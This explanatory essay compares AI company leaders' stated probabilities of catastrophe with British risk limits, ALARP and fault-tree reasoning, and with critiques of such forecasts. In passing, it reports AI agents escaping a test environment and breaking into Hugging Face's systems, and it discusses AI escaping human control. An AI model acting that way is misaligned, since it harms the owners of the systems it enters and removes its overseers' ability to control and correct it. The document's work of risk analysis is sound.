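# AI company leaders' stated probabilities of catastrophe and the risks society tolerates from other technologies

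## The comparison and the terms it needs

Several heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly estimated the probability that the technology will lead to catastrophe. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), and speakers differ over which event it covers and by what date. Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and chemical works set limits on the probability of disaster, and an operator whose plant exceeds the limit must, in principle, change or close the plant. Critics of the AI companies compare the estimates with these limits and conclude that no AI developer is acceptably safe.

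Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Washington audience in September 2025 that AI had a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks arising from work, limits the risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public to 1 in 10,000 per year. The limit appears in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how HSE makes decisions.

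Amodei's probability is 2,500 times the British limit, but we can't conclude much from that ratio yet. Amodei gave no period and did not say exactly what would count as "badly", while the British limit concerns the death of one person within one year. People dispute whether the two numbers can be compared, and the answer depends on some terms that safety regulators use more strictly than most people do.

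### Risk, and who bears it

In safety work, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A gas leak, for example, is rarer than a fall on uneven pavement but much more likely to kill. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition, following an international safety standard. Other standards use the word more loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. The safety definition counts only harm. Benefits are considered later, when someone decides how much risk to accept, so we can ask how dangerous AI is before asking whether it is worth the danger.

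HSE also distinguishes risk from hazard. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid. The risk is the chance that the hazard will damage something people value in a way the assessor has specified. A statement of risk therefore needs a named harm, which is an awkward requirement for AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability of what is exposed. For extinction, E is enormous because it covers every human life from the catastrophe onwards. Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction usually specify the hazard in H only as "AI".

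Individual risk, one of two measures of risk that regulators use, is the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. In the late 1990s, gas use killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide. That figure is an average, and tenants whose landlords skipped boiler checks faced a higher risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took enforcement action against those landlords even though the national average was low.

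Societal risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills at least a given number of people at once, as a train crash can. It can differ between two places even when individual risk is the same. Suppose two towns have 10,000 residents each. In the first, accidents with farm machinery kill one resident a year on average. In the second, the only danger is a chemical works that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exploding and killing the whole town. In both towns, each resident's individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and the expected number of deaths is one a year. The towns differ only in societal risk, but few people would regard them as equally well protected.

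In the extreme case of human extinction, each person's individual risk equals the probability of the catastrophe. That figure doesn't reflect the fact that no one would survive, so a limit on individual risk, such as the British 1 in 10,000, can be a lenient standard for AI.

### Tolerable, acceptable, and as low as reasonably practicable

HSE distinguishes between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risks, though the two words are near synonyms in ordinary speech. People put up with a tolerable risk to gain some benefit, but expect those responsible to keep reducing it. Drivers, for example, risk driving on the motorway to get to work, but still want crash barriers. An acceptable risk needs no further reduction. Electricity, for example, carries a risk of death of around one in a million a year, but hardly anyone thinks about electrocution when switching on a lamp. HSE adds that a risk can be tolerable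 to society even if not every individual agrees to run it.

A risk limit is a numerical ceiling on the probability of a stated harm. For example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises against most housing developments near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death from the plant would exceed 10 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues call a risk limit a "risk threshold".

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. It sets no numerical limit. For example, a landlord must pay for a yearly boiler check, which is cheap and prevents deaths, but need not remove the whole street's gas supply. The test deliberately favours safety by requiring precautions even when they cost somewhat more than they are worth.

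HSE combines limits and ALARP in a three-band scheme. It developed the scheme for nuclear power stations, published it in 1988 and later extended it to work hazards in general. The table gives the boundaries for a yearly risk of death.

| Band | Member of the public | Worker | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Change the activity or stop it, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
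| Tolerable if reduced | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Assess the risk, bring it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it from time to time |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, apart from any precaution that is still reasonably practicable |

In the middle band, an activity's benefits are the reason for accepting its risk, and the regulator weighs the cost of each extra precaution against the harm it would prevent. In the top band, HSE applies an "equity-based criterion", under which everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection, even if others would gain from the risk. The value of a factory's products would not ordinarily justify exposing its neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The case against AI developers relies on this criterion, because the leaders' own figures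 would seem to put AI far into the top band.

HSE describes the boundaries as guidelines to be used with common sense, proposes them only for risks of death, and remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite". Most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, for example, the fatality rate in British agriculture, forestry and related trades was about 1 in 13,000, a small fraction of the limit for workers. Hazards near the upper limits also tend to provoke public opposition, which often decides whether a risk is accepted before the limit is applied.

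The scheme is also less uniform than a table suggests. In its document on nuclear power, HSE says that the approach has spread to other industries but that the limits need not be the same everywhere, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. According to the 2001 account, tolerability can also differ between societies, and between peace and war. In June 2025 HSE was preparing to republish the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

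### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument against the AI developers looks like this:

1. The leaders of AI companies sincerely give these probabilities of catastrophe.
2. The numbers carry information about the real risk.
3. Society sets far lower limits for other dangerous technologies.
4. The stated probabilities and the limits can be compared.
5. Nothing about AI's benefits or circumstances justifies a much higher limit.

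Therefore no AI developer is acceptably safe.

"Acceptably safe" could mean that a developer's risk is in the lowest band, or only that it is outside the top one. The looser reading is the fairer test because many legitimate industries are in the middle band. If the five premises hold, the developers fail even this test.

Any one of the five premises could be false even if the other four are true. For example, an executive might not be sincere, and might exaggerate the danger to make a product sound powerful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects that explanation. In a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was warning of extinction in 2015, before the company existed and before he had anything to gain. That is decent evidence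 that Altman's worry was real, but little evidence about whether another executive means a particular percentage a decade later.

An executive can sincerely believe an estimate that is nonetheless poor. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's pre-trial testimony from December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which he said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates come from. He attributed a 25 percent figure to the economist Daron Acemoglu, but knew only that it was Acemoglu's best guess. An executive who was bluffing could also, by luck, name a figure close to the truth.

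The third premise is the easiest to check because regulators publish their risk limits, though those limits may not match the risks society tolerates in practice.

Comparing the figures is harder, because the limits apply to different events. HSE's 1 in 10,000 concerns the death of one person. In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell used a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for the failure of a European nuclear plant, as reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). In his testimony, he put the extinction risk that humanity would find reasonable closer to 1 in 100 million a year. The strictest of these figures is 10,000 times lower than the most lenient, so any ratio between the AI leaders' numbers and a limit depends heavily on which limit is used.

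Someone could also accept the first four premises but reject the last, arguing that AI's promised benefits are large enough, or rivalry between states intense enough, to justify an exception. HSE's remark about peace and war leaves a little room for that. But an exemption from a rule that binds other industries needs a defence, and the top band of the scheme is meant to exclude general appeals to benefits.

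The argument also lacks a premise about how much of the total danger each company adds. It needs one because Amodei's 25 percent is about how AI turns out for the world, while the conclusion is about individual developers.

If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support without becoming false. A developer could be dangerous even if every executive's estimate were worthless.

### Who has pressed it

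Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has been the argument's main advocate, and he first made it without numbers. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a United States Senate forum that further progress towards machines that match people in every relevant ability would be "an unacceptable risk" if safety and understanding stayed at their present level. He proposed that developers should have to prove to a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. By February 2026 he was comparing the leaders' probabilities with the nuclear limit and finding that they exceeded it by a factor of many millions. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported his charge against the companies that month. Russell also urged governments, in remarks to NDTV, to set an acceptable level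 of risk for each type of consequence.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made a related demand that AI firms calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, which he calls the Compton constant. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark's demand implies that the firms have not yet calculated this probability rigorously, which is a reason for caution about the second premise.

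Russell's testimony contains a version of the argument that depends much less on that premise. He said that nothing in the statements of the executives and other experts gives reason to believe that the risk is anywhere near 1 in 100 million a year. This counts against the developers even if the 25 percent figure is far off, as long as nobody can show that the true figure is very low. Regulators of hazardous sites reason in much the same way. In Britain, the operator of such a site often has to submit a safety case, a written demonstration that it understands the dangers and controls them, and an operator who could only report that the experts disagreed would not meet that requirement. This version of the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that no developer has shown itself to be acceptably safe, which leaves open the possibility that one of them is.

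## What AI company leaders have said

Amodei and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, have given the best-known percentages. Altman and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, have warned of serious danger without giving a number. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is much more optimistic than Amodei. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, has given a more precise estimate than any of these leaders.

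### Amodei, from 2023 to 2026

At a Fortune magazine conference in Utah on 10 July 2023, a Fortune journalist asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He didn't give a timeframe.

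In the same session he sorted the dangers of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. He thought that within a couple of years people might use models that were good at science and biology to do "very bad things". Later still, systems that act on their own might become hard to stop, and he placed existential risk at the extreme end of that danger. His 10 or 20 percent risk almost certainly did not refer to bias and misinformation, since they already existed. His words fit both deliberate misuse and loss of control, neither of which has to end in extinction.

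A wider range, 10 to 25 percent, is also attributed to him. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) calls it his p(doom), while in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) describes it as his estimate of "a catastrophic outcome". Neither article mentions when or where he gave the range. It is consistent with his other statements, but without his exact words we can't tell which event he meant.

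The 25 percent figure from September 2025 is better sourced, because Amodei gave it on stage at an Axios conference on the 17th. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked for his p(doom). Amodei replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of their going "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* quotes the sentence as beginning "I think", so the figure was his own belief, not a summary of what others believe. Axios' report defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not use those words in his answer.

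His two figures also add up to 100 percent. If he meant them literally, he counted every middling future, such as one in which AI is merely disappointing or does damage from which society recovers, as either very good or very bad. More likely he was speaking loosely and had no precise definition of "badly" in mind.

His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises, describes his fears in more detail. Biology worried him most, and he saw a serious risk of a major attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him. He also saw AI companies as a danger because they could use their products to brainwash their customers. He expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

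Amodei didn't connect this list to his 25 percent, so we have to guess which items it includes. It probably includes a biological attack on that scale and a lasting AI-backed dictatorship. It is less likely to include job losses on their own, because he expected half of those jobs to be disrupted, and if that alone made the future go "really, really badly", his probability should have been well above 25 percent. It could still include mass unemployment that society failed to cope with. Since several of the outcomes he probably counted would leave most people alive, his 25 percent is not an estimate of extinction.

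By September 2026 Amodei had stopped giving a single number. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he shared the concern and what probability he would assign, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* and NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* report his answer on the probability in almost the same words. He said he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, but a 10 percent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He preferred to say that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" if the industry takes the right paths and could be higher than 10 percent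 if it takes the wrong ones.

He described the right paths as ones where companies, and to some extent countries, work together on the pace of development. He thought going too slowly was also dangerous, because the wrong people would then end up in charge of the technology.

This answer splits one probability into parts. The overall chance of a bad outcome is the chance of taking the wrong path multiplied by the danger on that path, plus the chance of taking the right path multiplied by the danger there. As an invented example, suppose the danger is 1 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one. If the industry is equally likely to take either, the overall probability is 20.5 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance of taking the right one, the overall probability is 4.9 percent. So anyone who believes there are two paths still has an overall probability, at least implicitly.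 Amodei did not state his. He did say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", but we can't tell from that whether his estimate had changed from 25 percent.

His new answer may not help him much against the critics. That same weekend he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging companies to slow the improvement of their models. He told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that the industry had lied about the risks "for too long". He would have had little reason to say either thing if he thought the industry was already on the path where the danger is very low. The probability that matters for judging a developer is the one for its actual path, and Amodei's answer suggests he thinks it is uncomfortably high.

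Anthropic has also listed the end of humanity among its risk factors for investors, according to the headline of a 26 October 2026 report in Fortune's *Dario Amodei*, the magazine's index of articles about him. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry is weak evidence of how likely anyone at Anthropic thinks the event is.

### Musk's second-hand range

Musk's figures are less well documented than Amodei's. Shontell puts Musk's p(doom) between 10 and 20 percent, Scribner at around 20 percent, and Axios at "as high as 20%". None of them mentions the occasion, the period, or what Musk meant by doom.

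Axios quotes Musk as saying in July 2025, shortly after xAI released its model Grok 4, that AI would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He gave no percentage, and the remark is as compatible with a 2 or 40 percent chance of disaster as with a 10 to 20 percent chance. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "Dario is right", and again gave no number.

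### Altman and other leaders who warn without a number

Altman has often talked about the danger. In 2023 he and Amodei signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to The New Indian Express. The statement gives no probability, so people could sign it whether they thought the risk was one in a thousand or one in two.

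Altman's tone has changed over time. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) still contrasted Amodei's gloom with Altman and Huang's past optimism. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). In the same period, he worried that people would use real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should be allowed to have it.

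On 11 September 2026, Sam Altman recorded a video interview with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief. Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) quotes him as calling it "unacceptable" to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody" by the end of the decade. The 10 percent was not his estimate. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that when Shontell asked whether the chance was 10 percent, he said he didn't know how anyone could work out such a figure. He said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", everyone involved had a tremendous responsibility, and that companies should take none of those risks, which he believed was possible.

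Altman therefore agrees with the critics that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable, but disagrees that OpenAI is taking such a risk. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he says that OpenAI has not taken a 10 percent risk and would not do so. But if he can't see how anyone could estimate the probability, it is unclear how he knows that OpenAI's risk is below 10 percent. He could reply that Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, is plainly too weak to threaten humanity, but that would not cover Astra's successors. Altman also says that no company has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in keeping with human values.

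Altman has also spoken about loss of control without giving a probability. According to Al Bayan's *ممكن بالتأكيد.. سام ألتمان يجيب عن السؤال الذي يرعب العالم*, an Arabic account of the Fortune interview, he said it was "certainly possible" that AI would become hard for humans to control. He added that current safety standards were not good enough for much more capable systems. Yet he is hopeful overall. In *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, Shontell (2026) summarizes his view that humanity can stay in control if the industry puts safety ahead of speed and competition.

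Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The remark, as quoted by Axios, includes no percentage, and the p(doom) of 10 percent sometimes attributed to Pichai may have been Fridman's own number. Pichai's two statements seem to contradict each other unless he meant that the danger is high before anyone responds to it and that he expects people to respond well. If so, he was making the same distinction that Amodei made on CNN a year later.

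Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposals in the September 2026 debate (NDTV Profit, 2026). The article attributes no probability of catastrophe to him.

Two senior figures at OpenAI gave warnings of a different kind that month. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" about the speed and direction of AI development, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, had just joined its board and its safety committee. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if developers build it "without more robust alignment". In that case, he wrote, "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which quotes him, gives no figure for how likely he thinks it is that developers will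 do this.

### Leaders who think the danger is overstated

Huang is the most prominent executive on the other side. He and Amodei argued publicly in the summer of 2025, when Fortune described the field as split between an "Nvidia camp" and an "Anthropic camp". In September 2026, OKDIARIO still listed him among those who see the risk differently, citing an interview that aired on the 20th. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI models, and chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September because investors feared a slowdown, so Huang has an obvious interest in keeping investors calm. That doesn't mean he is wrong, and Anthropic's leaders have their own interests too.

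Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, comes closer to a direct answer. Scribner reports that LeCun considers any guess at p(doom) a wild one but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone can be confident of this ranking without being able to estimate either probability. It might reassure people who worry more about AI than about nuclear war, but it doesn't show that the risk is small by a regulator's standards unless the probability of nuclear holocaust is itself very small.

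Because of these dissenters, the evidence supports only a narrow version of the first premise. Amodei has said on the record that the chance of catastrophe or worse is around one in ten, journalists attribute similar figures to Musk, and several other leaders regard the danger as serious. The industry as a whole has not given such a figure, although the critics' argument is sometimes put as though it had.

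### What employees have said

Employees of AI companies have been more specific than their chief executives. Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, for about three years. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic only a few months before he quit. A journalist who interviewed him said on PBS NewsHour (transcript published by the station TPT) that Anthropic's reputation for safety had drawn him there.

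Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He gave no percentage, and "could" is consistent with almost any probability. Hubinger, not Coxon, gave the estimate of 10 percent within the next decade that The New Indian Express attributes to Coxon.

Coxon also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the leaders' public statements are more likely to understate their worry than to exaggerate it. His claim rests on one person's account of private conversations, but he gave up his job to make it. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), rejects the idea that AI will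 wipe out humanity by 2030 and thinks that talk of the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse, but he accepts that Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies think. Coxon's testimony is therefore much better evidence of whether insiders are sincere than of whether they are right.

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon within hours. In a post reproduced in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he agreed that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

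Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. His warning concerned future systems, and he considers the risk from today's models low. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* quotes him explaining that he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

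Hubinger's estimate specifies an event, a period and a cause, which none of the leaders' percentages does. But "more than 10 percent" gives only a lower limit. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), can also be read as the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it will do so, which is a much stronger claim.

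Some people took his post for a blunder and others for calculated advertising, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion. The advertising theory doesn't fit the content well, because a company trying to impress investors with the power of its products would gain little from a senior researcher admitting that it has no plan for controlling them.

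Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a higher figure. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that he told a conference on 23 October 2026 that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years. RadarOnline is a celebrity news site, so a recording of his words would be a better source.

### The statements side by side

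The table lists executives and a board member first, then current and former employees. A dash means the speaker didn't specify that item in the reported statement.

| Speaker and role | Date | Number | Event | Period | Condition | Where said, and who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10 July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | – | – | On stage in Utah; Oreskovic |
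| Amodei | Not reported | 10–25% | "A catastrophic outcome" (Scribner's words) | – | – | Second-hand; Scribner, Shontell |
| Amodei | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | On stage in Washington; Axios |
| Amodei | 12–13 September 2026 | None: "very low", or above 10% | "Something going wrong" | – | Right path, or wrong path | CNN interview; Hindustan Times, NDTV |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Not reported | 10–20% | p(doom) | – | – | Second-hand; Shontell |
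| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 11 September 2026 | None: calls 10% "unacceptable" | "Killing everybody" | By the end of the decade | – | Fortune video interview; Business Standard |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | 2025 | None: "pretty high" | p(doom) | – | – | Lex Fridman's podcast; Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Not reported | None: less likely than nuclear holocaust | p(doom) | – | – | Post on X; Scribner |
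| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | September 2026 | None: "I expect" | Permanent loss of control | – | Superintelligence without better alignment | Written statement; Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic team leader | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | – | Post on X; Attack of the Fanboy |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | None: "could" | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | – | Post on X; NDTV |
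| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | 23 October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | – | Conference talk; RadarOnline |

### How the events differ

Scribner writes that doom is "in the eye of the beholder", since some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. News reports often list the numbers together despite this difference. Axios, for example, presents Hubinger's position as one that influential figures have held for years, then cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Amodei's 25 percent chance of things going really badly. Things could go really badly without humans going extinct, so Amodei may well be more hopeful than Hinton despite giving a higher number.

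Amodei's 25 percent covers every way things could go really badly, including extinction. His probability of extinction over the same period therefore can't be higher than 25 percent, but it could be far lower. If he thought a bad outcome had a one in five chance of killing everyone, his probability of extinction would be 5 percent, less than half of Hubinger's estimate. If he thought the chance was four in five, it would be 20 percent. His statements in these interviews don't show which is closer.

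Losing control of AI is different from extinction, though it may lead to it. Christiano expects that badly aligned superintelligence would permanently escape human control, but says only that most people "could" die. Altman told Fortune that nobody should take actions that risk "losing control of the future to AI". That would rule out even a future in which everyone survives under AI systems they can't correct or switch off. Someone who counts such a future as doom will give a higher probability of doom than someone who counts only extinction, even if both make the same predictions.

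In misuse scenarios, people remain in charge of AI and use it to cause harm. The biological attack that Amodei described in January 2026 would be among the worst disasters in history but would leave most of humanity alive. Regulators already have a category for such an event, societal risk. The British limits, set by HSE, cover only deaths, so they don't apply to whatever part of Amodei's 25 percent refers to outcomes such as an AI-backed dictatorship or mass unemployment.

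The periods also differ. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Coxon and Altman were speaking of the end of the decade, then a little over four years away. A 10 percent chance of extinction within four years is a more urgent danger than the same chance over ten. Amodei and Musk gave no period for their percentages in any of these reports, so their figures could refer to the next ten years or the next hundred.

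## Whether a stated probability can serve as a risk estimate

Critics of the AI companies rely on the leaders' stated probabilities being informative about the real risk. These probabilities are somewhat informative, but much less so than the figures a nuclear operator gives its regulator, because people use "probability" to mean two different things.

### Engineered frequencies and degrees of belief

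To estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They calculate each part's failure rate from the failures counted in tests and maintenance records, then combine the rates using the rules of probability.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in every 10,000 times they are needed (1/100 × 1/100). If the plant needs emergency cooling once every ten years, it will lose that cooling about once in 100,000 years.

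But the pumps may not be independent. One flood could disable both, or one technician could fit the same faulty seal to each. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. That cause alone stops all cooling once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide in only 0.009 × 0.009 of demands, about 1 in 12,000, so the total is about 1 in 925. Cooling is nearly eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the pumps failed independently. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

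A leader's percentage is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly he expects catastrophe. Neither Amodei's figures nor Musk's came with a published model, so nobody can use them to find a specific point of failure, such as a faulty seal. Axios reports that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Someone who uses it that way means that he can't rule out catastrophe, not that he has calculated a one in ten chance of it.

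This difference is hard to see when both figures are written as percentages. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific although no data support it. Her article also shows how easily such estimates change when repeated, because she turns his "within the next decade" into "by 2030".

Something closer to a fault tree is possible for parts of the problem. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the risk of a biological attack into stages, from the idea through acquiring and growing the pathogen to releasing it, and asking separate assessors about each. Outsiders could then see which stage affects the estimate most. But the stages also have shared causes. A group skilled enough to grow a pathogen is probably better than average at releasing one, so multiplying the stages' probabilities as if they were independent would understate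 the risk.

### The case that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

The best-known criticism of these probabilities is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or showing a good record on other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

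Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers have crashed, and the group they choose is called a reference class. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The deaths AI has caused so far don't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few for a reliable trend, and that a trend would describe today's technology when the worry is about future systems.

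Theory can sometimes help estimate the probability of an event that no one has observed. No human has seen an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting machine.

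A forecaster's record is weak evidence of how well they estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there G's score barely suffers under the usual scoring formulas. With a floor of ε, F's average advantage is of the order of ε² under one such formula, the logarithmic score, and ε³ under another, the Brier score. Luck causes far larger differences, so we would need roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, to tell F from G with confidence. For a 1 percent floor, that means a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic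 score and a trillion under the Brier score.

This calculation is a weaker objection to estimates of 10 percent. With the floor at 10 percent, the same formulas give about ten thousand forecasts and a million, and a large forecasting site could collect ten thousand. The bigger problem is that forecasting skill may not transfer from one subject to another. An excellent record on elections, for example, wouldn't justify believing someone's forecast that aliens would land within a year.

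Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that a claim is scientific only if people can prove or disprove it. A stated 10 percent chance of extinction fails that test because humanity would probably survive whether the chance were 10 percent or 1 percent, and nobody would be left to record an extinction.

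Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about how officials use stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of these probabilities.

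### How defenders of the numbers reply

Engineering estimates of rare disasters also rest on judgment, because nobody has observed a reactor for 100,000 years. Engineers decide which failures to include in the fault tree, and they often have to guess how many of those failures share a cause. In the pump example, one such guess changed the estimate elevenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this point when they describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree.

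This reply only partly closes the gap. An engineer's guess about shared causes appears in a document where other engineers can challenge it, and they can also test a pump. Khlaaf's demand therefore makes most sense when applied to the parts of an estimate. We can't observe a one-in-a-million accident rate directly, but we can find out that a pump fails more often than its maker claimed. Amodei has published no component estimates for his 25 percent, so others can't test it this way.

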